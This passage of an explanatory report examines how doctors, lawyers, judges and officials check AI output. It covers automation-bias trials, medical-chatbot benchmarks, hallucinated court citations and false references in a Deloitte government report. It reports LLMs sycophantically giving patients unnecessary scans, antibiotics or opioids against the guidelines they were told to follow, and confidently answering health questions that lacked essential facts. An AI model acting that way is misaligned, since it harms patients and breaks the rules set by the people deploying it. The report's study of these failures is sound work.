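
Those are the company's own counts. The best check on them is a study of the platform's usage that Patel and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. It isn't fully independent, since three of its authors work for OpenEvidence, as the Swiss physician Jeannot (2026) points out in *OpenEvidence*. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. These users include physician assistants and nurse practitioners, so the study confirms the scale but not the two-thirds figure for doctors.

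According to Jeannot's summary, 33% of the questions were about treatment and 14% about diagnosis, although most published tests of medical AI concern diagnosis or exam questions. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of doctors' questions fell outside their field. Doctors probably gain most from advice on such questions, but they are least likely to notice when it is wrong.

Physicians also use AI systems other than OpenEvidence. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reports that 81% of physicians in an American Medical Association survey used some form of AI professionally. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians’ AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* describes a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries, 83% of whom used ChatGPT. Many doctors must therefore use more than one system, which protects patients only if the systems make different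 mistakes.

Not everyone who uses a chatbot defers to it. Ben Long, a doctor in Mississippi, told The New York Times that he first used OpenEvidence to look up facts but now treats it as "a consultant, a thought partner".

### Are specialist tools more accurate?

A doctor might reasonably expect a tool built for medicine to make fewer medical mistakes than a general chatbot. In June 2026, Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York medical center, published a study in *Nature Medicine* that found the opposite. They compared OpenEvidence and a similar tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives these scores:

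| Test | OpenEvidence | UpToDate | Best general chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing exam questions | 89.6% | 88.4% | 97.4% (Gemini) |
| Open-ended health conversations | 62.6% | 61.3% | 88.0% (GPT) |

The general chatbots also did better on 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that peer reviewers had objected that general models may have learned the answers to the two public tests in training, and that a panel of AI models had graded the responses. The researchers added the 100 questions in response, and three physicians assessed each answer without knowing which system had written it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved, thought the new questions were the most compelling part of the study, but noted that general chatbots write more fluently, which gives them an advantage when people rank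 answers.

OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, saying they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann said the team had made the required disclosures and stood by its results. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed the general models, but the company had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

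The scores are also out of date. In September 2026, OpenEvidence released three new models for clinicians and announced that one of them, Darwin, had scored 100% on licensing exam questions (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). It's now unclear which kind of tool is more accurate, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a tool is safer to defer to just because it was made for medicine.

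### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tests whether doctors catch a chatbot's mistakes. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians were given unaltered recommendations, and the other half were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

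According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points for listing plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or contradicted each one, for their top diagnosis and for proposing sensible next steps. Those who saw no planted errors scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who did. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% without planted errors and 76.1% with them.

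These averages include the three cases on which both groups saw unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians who saw planted errors scored about 62% for their top diagnosis on the other three. They often reached a good diagnosis despite the bad advice, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants corrected only about 20% of the wrong answers they received. The comparison suggests that expertise helps, but it is rough because the physicians could earn partial credit and consult other references.

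Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source lowers diagnostic scores. A misleading referral letter or a confident but mistaken colleague might have done the same damage. If so, the trial shows that doctors are fallible, but not that they are biased toward machines. The trial can't rule this out, because every physician received AI advice and none received the same errors from a person.

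A better trial would give the same cases to five groups of physicians. One group would receive no advice. Two would receive identically worded correct advice, attributed to an AI in one group and to a senior colleague in the other. The last two would receive identically worded wrong advice with the same two attributions. If physicians scored 14 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice under both labels, Zwaan and colleagues would be right. If the gap were 14 points under the AI label and five under the colleague label, the nine-point difference would be the effect of believing that the advice came from a machine. The trial would need far more than 44 physicians, because a difference between two gaps is harder to estimate than a single gap. Researchers should also record which findings the physicians checked.

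A hospital deciding whether to buy a chatbot should look most closely at the group without advice. Suppose physicians score 90.5% with good advice and 62% with bad advice, as in the calculation above. If they would score 85% unaided, the chatbot raises their average only if its advice is wrong in fewer than about one in five cases. If they would score 75% unaided, it helps even when nearly half of its advice is wrong.

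Even if Zwaan and colleagues are right, shared mistakes remain a problem. A doctor may follow a colleague's bad advice as readily as a chatbot's, but hundreds of thousands of doctors use OpenEvidence, so its mistakes can reach far more of them than a colleague's can. A follow-up trial, described in a later section, tested whether warnings reduce the harm.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

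A doctor who follows a bad recommendation may still learn from what happens to the patient. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 self-described physicians recruited online. Each saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the drug's effect was the same in both groups. After each decision, the physician learned immediately whether the patient had recovered.

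| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recover without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
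| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from many patients because of a meaningless label. In the second, they also came to believe that an ineffective drug worked.

The physicians' decisions could make the false labels look accurate. On the average figures in the first experiment, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others, because more of the "high sensitivity" patients got the drug. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare the treated patients alone, 70% of whom recovered in each group. The same could happen in a real hospital if doctors withheld a treatment from patients whom an AI wrongly expected to benefit little. Those patients would do worse, and the hospital's records would seem to support the AI.

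That can't explain the second experiment, in which patients recovered at the same rate with or without the drug. To discover that the drug was useless, physicians had to see how patients did without it, and on average they left only six or seven of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated.

The setting was highly artificial, since physicians knew nothing about the disease except what they saw, and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring may be sensible in that position, because doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. This argument justifies the physicians' early decisions better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

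The experiments also don't resolve Zwaan and colleagues' objection, because no group saw the same labels from a human source. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that the researchers hadn't explicitly attributed to an AI. That suggests the problem is how people learn from labels in general. Physicians who considered the AI more reliable didn't follow its labels significantly more, so stated trust predicted behavior poorly, as it did in Skitka's flight simulator study.

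### The cost of refusing good advice

In the planted-error trials the AI was wrong by design, but on some medical tasks AI is now right more often than doctors. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at emergency-room triage, choosing diagnostic tests and managing cases. The study's 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur et al.), reported a median score of 86% for the model on a set of difficult management cases. Physicians in an earlier trial had scored 34% with conventional references and 41% with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

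The model worked from written information that somebody else had gathered, and it couldn't examine a patient or see whether one looked frightened. However, o1-preview dates from 2024, and today's best models are considerably stronger. These results support Bjerring and Busch's case for deference on questions that a doctor can describe fully in writing, but less so at the bedside, where the doctor may have evidence that she hasn't given the model.

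Doctors given a good AI don't necessarily benefit from it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Those with GPT-4 gained only about two of those 16 points, either because they rejected its correct answers or didn't ask it the right questions.

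Doctors can harm patients by relying on AI too little as well as too much. A patient with a torn aorta may die if the doctor dismisses a chatbot's correct warning or believes its wrong diagnosis of a stroke. A hospital that trains its staff only to distrust AI could reduce deaths from following wrong advice but increase deaths from ignoring correct advice, so hospitals should measure both kinds of error.

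Malpractice law may give doctors more reason to follow an AI than to override it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. That risk would discourage bad overrides, but also those that correct the AI's mistakes.

### AI support in real clinics

The largest test of an LLM in everyday care so far comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues from Penda and OpenAI compared clinicians with and without an LLM assistant across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. The assistant ran in the background of the electronic record, checked what the clinician had entered and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician made the final decision.

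Independent physicians then reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. For every 100 diagnostic errors made by clinicians without it, those with it made about 84 over the same number of visits. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so a real benefit could be hard to detect from these reports. OpenAI made the model and helped run the study, so an independent repeat would be useful.

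How the assistant worked may matter as much as its accuracy. Clinicians recorded their own findings first, and the assistant interrupted mostly when it detected a problem. Clinicians therefore had their own opinion to compare with the advice, whereas a doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis may not. The study didn't compare the two arrangements, so this is only a plausible explanation.

The evidence is stronger for a narrower kind of AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without an AI that sorted the X-rays by risk and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower with the AI. Early detection can include cancers that would never have caused harm, but the trial did test radiologists and AI working together on real patients.

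Such evidence is still scarce for chatbots. Ghassemi told Spichak that researchers have "insufficient evidence" that any of the competing clinical systems improve patient outcomes. The short-term benefits could also shrink if doctors lose skills. A study of colonoscopy raised this possibility, which a later section examines.

### Errors that affect many patients alike

Hospitals had problems with shared errors before they used chatbots. Many US hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues found that it predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs, a pattern that doctors could not detect from one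 patient's score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it automatically selected for extra care, and correcting the disparity would have raised this to 46.5%.

A model for predicting sepsis failed in a different way. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it from Epic, a large supplier of electronic medical records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). At the usual threshold, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Staff who trusted the model could be falsely reassured when it raised no alert, and staff tired of false alarms could ignore a correct one. As in the previous case, outside researchers found the fault by comparing the algorithm's output with records from thousands of patients.

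LLMs also have failures of their own, including sycophancy. Sycophantic errors usually vary between users, but many patients want the same unnecessary treatments. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 19 LLMs play an emergency doctor in 1,425 simulated conversations. Another LLM played a patient who kept asking for a brain scan for a migraine, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or opioids for a strained back. The "doctors" were told to follow medical guidelines, which advised against all three.

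Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never gave in, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave in 64% of the time, and Mistral Medium 3.1 did so in all 75 of its conversations. Across all models, patients got the scan in 44% of conversations, antibiotics in 38% and opioids in 27%. Two physicians who read a sample of the conversations agreed almost perfectly with the AI judges on whether a model had given in.

An average can hide a consistent weakness here too. GPT-5 gave in to 17% of requests overall, but only to requests for brain scans, agreeing to 52% of them. Peng and colleagues didn't test doctors, who also prescribe unnecessary antibiotics under pressure, so the study doesn't show that LLMs are worse. But doctors in the same hospital vary in how they respond to insistent patients, and a hospital that uses one model as a first point of contact loses most of that variation. The tests date from October 2025, and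 newer models in the sample weren't consistently more resistant, so a buyer should test the version it plans to use.

Systems also differ in the direction of their mistakes. In one structured test, ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for the public, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of true emergencies. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, gave OpenEvidence the same cases and found that it tended to err toward caution. Unneeded emergency visits are usually better than missed emergencies, but overcautious advice to all of a region's doctors could fill its emergency departments.

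A chatbot can also answer confidently when it lacks essential information. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 health conversations and had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reply to what was left. A good reply would ask for the missing facts or make clear that the answer depended on them. Three clinicians, including Afrasyab, assessed 50 of the replies and by majority vote judged 46% inappropriately confident. The two independent clinicians disagreed about how much caution is enough, with individual figures of 48% and 30%.

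Four AI judges, one from each company, on average called only 24% of the same replies overconfident. A hospital that used such a judge to monitor its chatbot would therefore count about half as many overconfident answers as the clinicians did. The sample was small, and some of the shortened messages could still be answered safely. But when Afrasyab looked only at clinical questions that had lost relevant information, the gap was wider, with clinicians calling 50% of the replies overconfident and the AI judges 21%.

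When doctors leave the same detail out of their case descriptions, a chatbot can lead them all to the same error. For example, doctors who suspect a stroke often don't measure blood pressure in both arms, so they can't report a difference that might point to a torn aorta. A chatbot that prompts them to take the measurement may save a patient with a torn aorta, but one that confidently diagnoses a stroke is likely to give the same wrong answer to every doctor who left it out.

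## Checking AI work in law and the courts

Courts have a safeguard that most clinics lack. Each side in a lawsuit usually has an opponent with a strong reason to find its mistakes, and a judge reads both sides' filings. Anyone can also look up whether a cited case exists. Both sides and the judge still miss some AI errors, and many legal questions have no agreed answer to check against.

### Counting invented citations

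Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material hallucinated by AI. It held 2,334 cases in November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. The total is indeed small compared with the tens of millions of new cases that US courts alone receive each year.

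Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content, plus a few rulings in which a judge's own use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't give an error rate, and it misses invented cases that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them. Coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get.

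The latest quarters are probably incomplete too. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, courts had decided about 1,630 of these cases by May 17, 2026, but the database listed only 1,455 that day, so Charlotin must have found the other 175 or so later. More late additions could shrink the decline between the second and third quarters, which is only 59 cases.

British counts of court cases affected by AI errors depend heavily on the rules for inclusion. The barrister Matthew Lee's collection reached 100 entries in October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). It includes suspected and disputed errors, many from tribunals that hear employment and immigration disputes. People representing themselves account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments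 and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Lee now says he was wrong to expect better technology to solve the problem.

A falling count could also mean that errors are getting harder to see. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, write that AI submissions sometimes cite nonexistent cases, but more often cite real cases that are irrelevant or that never considered the point in question. They are describing what they see in practice as lawyers and give no figures. Charlotin's database also records misdescribed cases, but only when a court has noticed them.

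The count could fall while the number of errors rises. Suppose lawyers cite 500 invented cases and misdescribe 500 real ones in a year, and courts catch 80% of the inventions and 10% of the misdescriptions, or 450 errors in all. The next year, better AI halves the inventions to 250, but wider use doubles the misdescriptions to 1,000. At the same rates, courts catch 300 errors. The count has fallen by a third, although the number of errors has risen from 1,000 to 1,250. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would have to read every case cited in a random sample of filings.

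### How errors get past lawyers

The lawyers in the 2023 case of the six nonexistent decisions had a chance to correct themselves. When the court asked about the decisions, they filed what they said were copies, but ChatGPT had written these too. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly for standing by the citations after others had questioned them.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most prosecutions in England and Wales, had a policy barring staff from using AI to make legal decisions and requiring human checks for accuracy. In April 2026, a senior CPS prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy for something he had allegedly done when he was 11. Despite this policy, her written record of the decision cited a nonexistent case, *R v J*, three times. Her superior confirmed the decision six days later. The error came to light only in October, after the CPS had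 given the record to the boy's lawyers.

The prosecutor said she had meant to cite a real 2009 decision, but the boy's lawyers replied that it didn't contain the legal propositions she had drawn from it. In late October, the High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error made no difference to the outcome. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) notes that the judgment never mentions AI. The Guardian, however, understands that the citation appeared in an AI summary during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor could have relied on AI without opening a chatbot, and a policy aimed at chatbots could easily miss that.

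Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that in an earlier extradition case, the CPS cited two nonexistent authorities in its first response, and a junior barrister carried them over into a second document. Nobody noticed the error when the court considered whether to allow the appeal. The junior barrister eventually questioned the authorities, shortly before the other side did.

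Opposing lawyers often find the cases that AI invents, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. A Texas judge sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied. This check is weaker if both sides rely on AI. In *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, Amir (2026) reports that a US judge removed lawyers from a case after discovering that both sides had used AI. Each side can still catch the other's invented cases, because the two sides' AI systems will often invent different ones. But if both systems misread the same real case in the same way, the two sides will agree about it and the judge will have little reason to read it.

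Checking citations also doesn't catch slanted material. An English police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked it to write a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime affected the victim. The officer wanted the highest sentence and the most "tear-jerking" statement possible. Copilot's draft drew on what the victim had said, but the Court of Appeal thought it read like advocacy. The sentencing judge had recognized this and relied on only two facts, that the attacker wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he would kill her. The appeal judges therefore left the 44-month sentence in place, but they called the officer's conduct "deplorable".

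The judge could discount the rhetoric because it was obvious. A more restrained prompt might have produced a statement that seemed to be in the victim's own words. If many officers used similar prompts, victims' statements would become more alike and more severe, and judges could not tell why from any single statement.

An Arizona court gave too much weight to an AI-generated video when sentencing a man for manslaughter. The victim's family had used AI to make the video, in which the man who had been shot dead appeared to address the judge. The judge then sentenced the killer to ten years. An appeals court threw out the sentence in autumn 2026 because the video wasn't reliable, as CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports. The killer must be sentenced again.

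### When an error enters a judgment

A lawyer's mistake usually affects one case, but later courts may repeat a judge's mistake, because judges look to earlier decisions for guidance and must follow those of higher courts.

The citations in a brief persuaded, or at least interested, Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of a California case, but when he looked them up, he couldn't find them. He wrote that he had almost put them in an order (Ars Technica, *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing*, 2025). A Georgia trial judge did issue an order that relied on nonexistent cases, and an appeals court later vacated it (Karabin, 2025).

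In those two cases, lawyers supplied the false citations. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that their own staff had drafted with AI. Between them, the orders misquoted state law, named people who weren't in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

One of the judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey, said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research despite a ban. Neals (2025) described the published opinion as an early draft that had skipped the usual reviews. The other, Henry Wingate of Mississippi, said a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help write a draft, which went out unreviewed. Wingate (2025) said he now requires a second clerk to review every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi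 DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court vacated a later injunction by Wingate in the same case and reassigned the case.

Both judges blamed a missed review, and a proper review might well have caught the errors. But the drafts looked finished enough that somebody published them, and a party to each lawsuit told the court about the mistakes.

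Neals's opinion was public for about three weeks. In three places it said that a court had refused to dismiss a lawsuit that the court had dismissed. Lawyers for investors suing a different drug company had already cited the opinion to support their case, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. After the other side's lawyers objected, the investors' lawyers said they would withdraw the citation. Neals removed the opinion from public view partly to stop anyone else from relying on it.

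Whether such an error spreads depends on how often judges cite the flawed judgment and how often they check what it says. Suppose each flawed judgment has m later judgments that would repeat its error unless the judge reads the original sources, and a share c of those judges do:

**New flawed judgments from each existing one = m × (1 − c)**

If each flawed judgment has five later ones that would repeat its error unchecked, and 90% of the judges check, it leads to an average of 0.5 new flawed judgments and the error dies out. If only 60% check, it leads to an average of two, and the fourth round of citations alone adds 16 flawed judgments. Real citations are much less regular, and most trial court opinions are rarely cited. Errors in appeals court decisions are therefore the greatest danger, because lower courts must follow those decisions.

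An invented case also becomes harder to detect once a judge relies on it in a judgment. In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, the High Court in London reminded lawyers to check AI research against authoritative sources, including the National Archives' database of judgments. That check exposes a case that doesn't exist, but not a false statement in a real judgment, because the judgment is in the database. AI research tools that search the same database could then repeat the statement to every lawyer who asks.

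### How judges use AI

Judges and their staff were using chatbots well before these incidents. In a UNESCO survey of 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and other legal staff in 96 countries, published in 2024, 44% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work. Only 9% said their organization had given them guidelines or training. Use has probably grown since then. The survey doesn't show how many judges let AI influence a decision.

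A total ban is hard to apply. Neals forbids generative AI for researching or drafting opinions but notes that ordinary legal research tools now have AI built in. The software that both judges' chambers use to check citations also includes AI, so their clerks have to check its work. US federal courts have interim guidance that allows staff to use and experiment with AI. Some judges see a larger role for it. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 2024 that he had come to think LLMs might help courts interpret legal texts.

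In the best experiment on judges with algorithmic help, researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, showed judges a risk score in a random half of about 1,900 bail cases. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that the score did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. The algorithm alone generally did worse than the judges, whether or not they saw its score. In the US city that Angelova and colleagues studied, by contrast, most judges lowered accuracy by overriding the algorithm. A court can't assume that an algorithm that outperforms judges in one place will do so in another.

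Judges might be more likely to defer to an LLM than to a risk score. A risk score gives a judge only a number, so she still has to find her own reasons, whereas an LLM can supply those too. Researchers could test this by planting errors in case summaries, some written by an LLM and some by a clerk, and counting how many from each reach the judges' draft rulings.

### Questions on which experts disagree

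Planted errors work only when the experimenter knows the right answer. But much of a judge's work is deciding what a vague rule requires, and qualified people often disagree about that. For such questions, researchers can compare the range of answers from AI systems with the range from people.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three trained examiners and 26 LLMs grade the same 15 essay answers from a mock version of Thailand's bar exam. Every grader had the question, a model answer and the official grading rules, which combine judgments of whether the conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is.

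The examiners and the LLMs largely agreed on ten of the answers. The other five all answered a question about when a director's actions bind the company. Some candidates reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule and omitted the statutory exception that decided the matter. The grading rules don't specify how serious that omission is. Two examiners treated the reasoning as good and gave scores of 6 to 8 out of 10, while the third treated it as unusable and gave 1 or 2.

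None of the 26 LLMs reproduced the third examiner's reading. Twenty-two scored in or near the other two examiners' range, three fell between that range and the third examiner's scores, and one small model, GPT-5.4 Nano, came close to the third examiner's scores but not consistently. The 22 included models of every size and price from every company tested. LLMs that had scored higher when tested on the exam were no closer to the third examiner's scores.

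The LLMs may have been right, since two of the three examiners agreed with them. We also can't tell from one examiner how common the strict reading is. If a third of all examiners shared it and each LLM were like an examiner picked at random, the chance of none of the 26 LLMs adopting it would be about one in 38,000. If only one examiner in 20 shared it, the chance would be about one in four. The study would need many more examiners, and more than one disputed question, to show that LLMs leave out a view common among experts.

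Even so, the result shows a problem with using agreement to judge whether an AI grades well. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, three leading LLMs scored 0.77 across the 15 answers and the three examiners scored 0.36. The gap comes entirely from the question that the rules don't address, since both groups scored 0.75 on the ten undisputed answers. An exam board that looked only at the overall scores might conclude that the LLMs are more dependable graders. But the examiners' disagreement shows that the board's rules need fixing, which the board would have missed with a panel of LLMs. The choice of reading changes a candidate's score by about five points out of 30, and the pass mark is 15.

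Law also depends on the judgment of people without legal training, especially about what is "reasonable". Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 LLMs and 500 Americans 25 questions, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take or how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home. About half of the people estimated the reasonable amount, and the rest estimated the ideal amount. Each LLM estimated the reasonable amount 20 times per question.

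The LLMs' answers generally fell within the range of people's answers but varied less. Sometimes an LLM treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The LLMs' answers were also more favorable to the government and to companies than people's answers, and closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues call these findings suggestive and want more research to confirm them. The questions gave almost no context, and the LLMs had to reply with a number and no reasoning, so the results may not hold when an LLM gets a full description of a case.

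The lower variation in LLM answers matters for juries, whose members are supposed to bring different experiences. Suppose one person in five thinks that a 40-minute traffic stop is unreasonable. A jury of 12 people picked at random would have a 93% chance of including at least one person with that view, who could make the others explain theirs. Twelve simulated jurors run on one LLM might include none. The tilt toward companies and the government could also matter outside court. If tenants get answers from chatbots that describe a landlord's conduct as reasonable, some will drop claims that a jury would have upheld, and no court will review the mistake.

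### Why disagreement matters in law

Legal systems use disagreement to find and correct their mistakes. The US Supreme Court often takes a case because lower appeals courts have answered the same question differently, which gives it competing arguments to compare. Outvoted judges publish dissents, which later courts sometimes adopt. Only one justice dissented in 1896 when the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains, but in 1954 the Court ruled unanimously against segregation in public schools. If judges in every court drew their reasoning from similar LLMs, fewer might write the opinion that later turns out to be right.

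Uniformity is also a legal ideal, because the outcome of a case shouldn't depend on which judge hears it. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges, varying how sympathetic the defendant was and which side precedent favored. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges but not GPT-4o, which followed precedent. Many people would prefer GPT-4o's consistency, at least where precedent is clear.

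Consistency is valuable when the law already gives an answer, such as when a deadline expires. It is much less valuable when courts are still working out what the law should be, because a mistaken answer that everyone accepts may go unchallenged for decades. Courts can identify unsettled questions by having several qualified people independently decide the same sample of cases. If those people disagree but the AI systems agree, the systems' agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

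### The Post Office convictions

British courts accepted the output of a faulty computer system for years. The Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office treated them as theft or false accounting by the people who ran the branches, and courts convicted more than 900 of these people between 1999 and 2015, mostly in prosecutions by the Post Office itself.

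The law made Horizon's records hard to challenge. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, had recommended dropping this requirement, partly because it thought that most computer errors were easy to detect or caused by mistakes in data entry. Parliament dropped it, and courts then presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of Horizon's faults, and a defendant who ran a village branch had no way to search them.

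Each court saw one person whose figures didn't add up, and dishonesty was a plausible explanation. The pattern became clear only when branch managers compared their experiences, and 555 people sued the Post Office together. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

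The presumption still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice began asking for evidence on whether to change it. It fits LLMs even less well than it fitted Horizon. An accounting program that reports a false shortfall has malfunctioned, and an expert with access to its records may be able to prove it. An LLM can invent a case while running as designed, so proof that it was working properly would not show that its answer was true.

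## Checking AI work in government policy

A defendant can dispute computer evidence in court, but people affected by a government policy usually see it only after officials have reviewed the evidence, compared the options and written a draft. An AI error in the early work can therefore affect all of the later work before the public has a chance to dispute it.

| Stage | What an AI error could look like | Who could notice |
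|---|---|---|
| Literature review | A study that doesn't exist, or a real study that found something else | Anyone who looks the study up, including its supposed author |
| Summary of public comments | An important objection is missing | The people who raised it |
| Options | A workable option never makes the list | Someone who already knows about it |
| Drafting | A safety limit or an exception is wrong | Specialists, affected companies and courts |
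| Individual decisions | Everyone in similar circumstances gets the same wrongful refusal | Applicants who compare their cases, or auditors |

Most of the documented cases involve false references, probably because they are the easiest of these errors to prove. When officials fail to consider an option, there is nothing to look up.

### False references in official reports

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a partly automated system that penalizes jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte's report, which cost A$440,000 according to Newsday (2025), cited research that doesn't exist. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, drew attention to the problem.

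Letters that DEWR later released show that Deloitte had cited two nonexistent books by Lisa Burton Crawford, a real legal scholar. In a statement accompanying the report, DEWR's *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, Deloitte also cited one of them as an example of the academic literature it had reviewed. Deloitte said it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarize a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had approved AI tools for analyzing computer code but complained that nobody had told it that AI caused the false references. It asked Deloitte to repay the final A$97,587.

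Deloitte (2025) apologized and admitted that it hadn't followed its own review processes. It corrected the report in September 2025, but DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page lists more corrections in February 2026. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes similar allegations about a Deloitte health report for a Canadian province.

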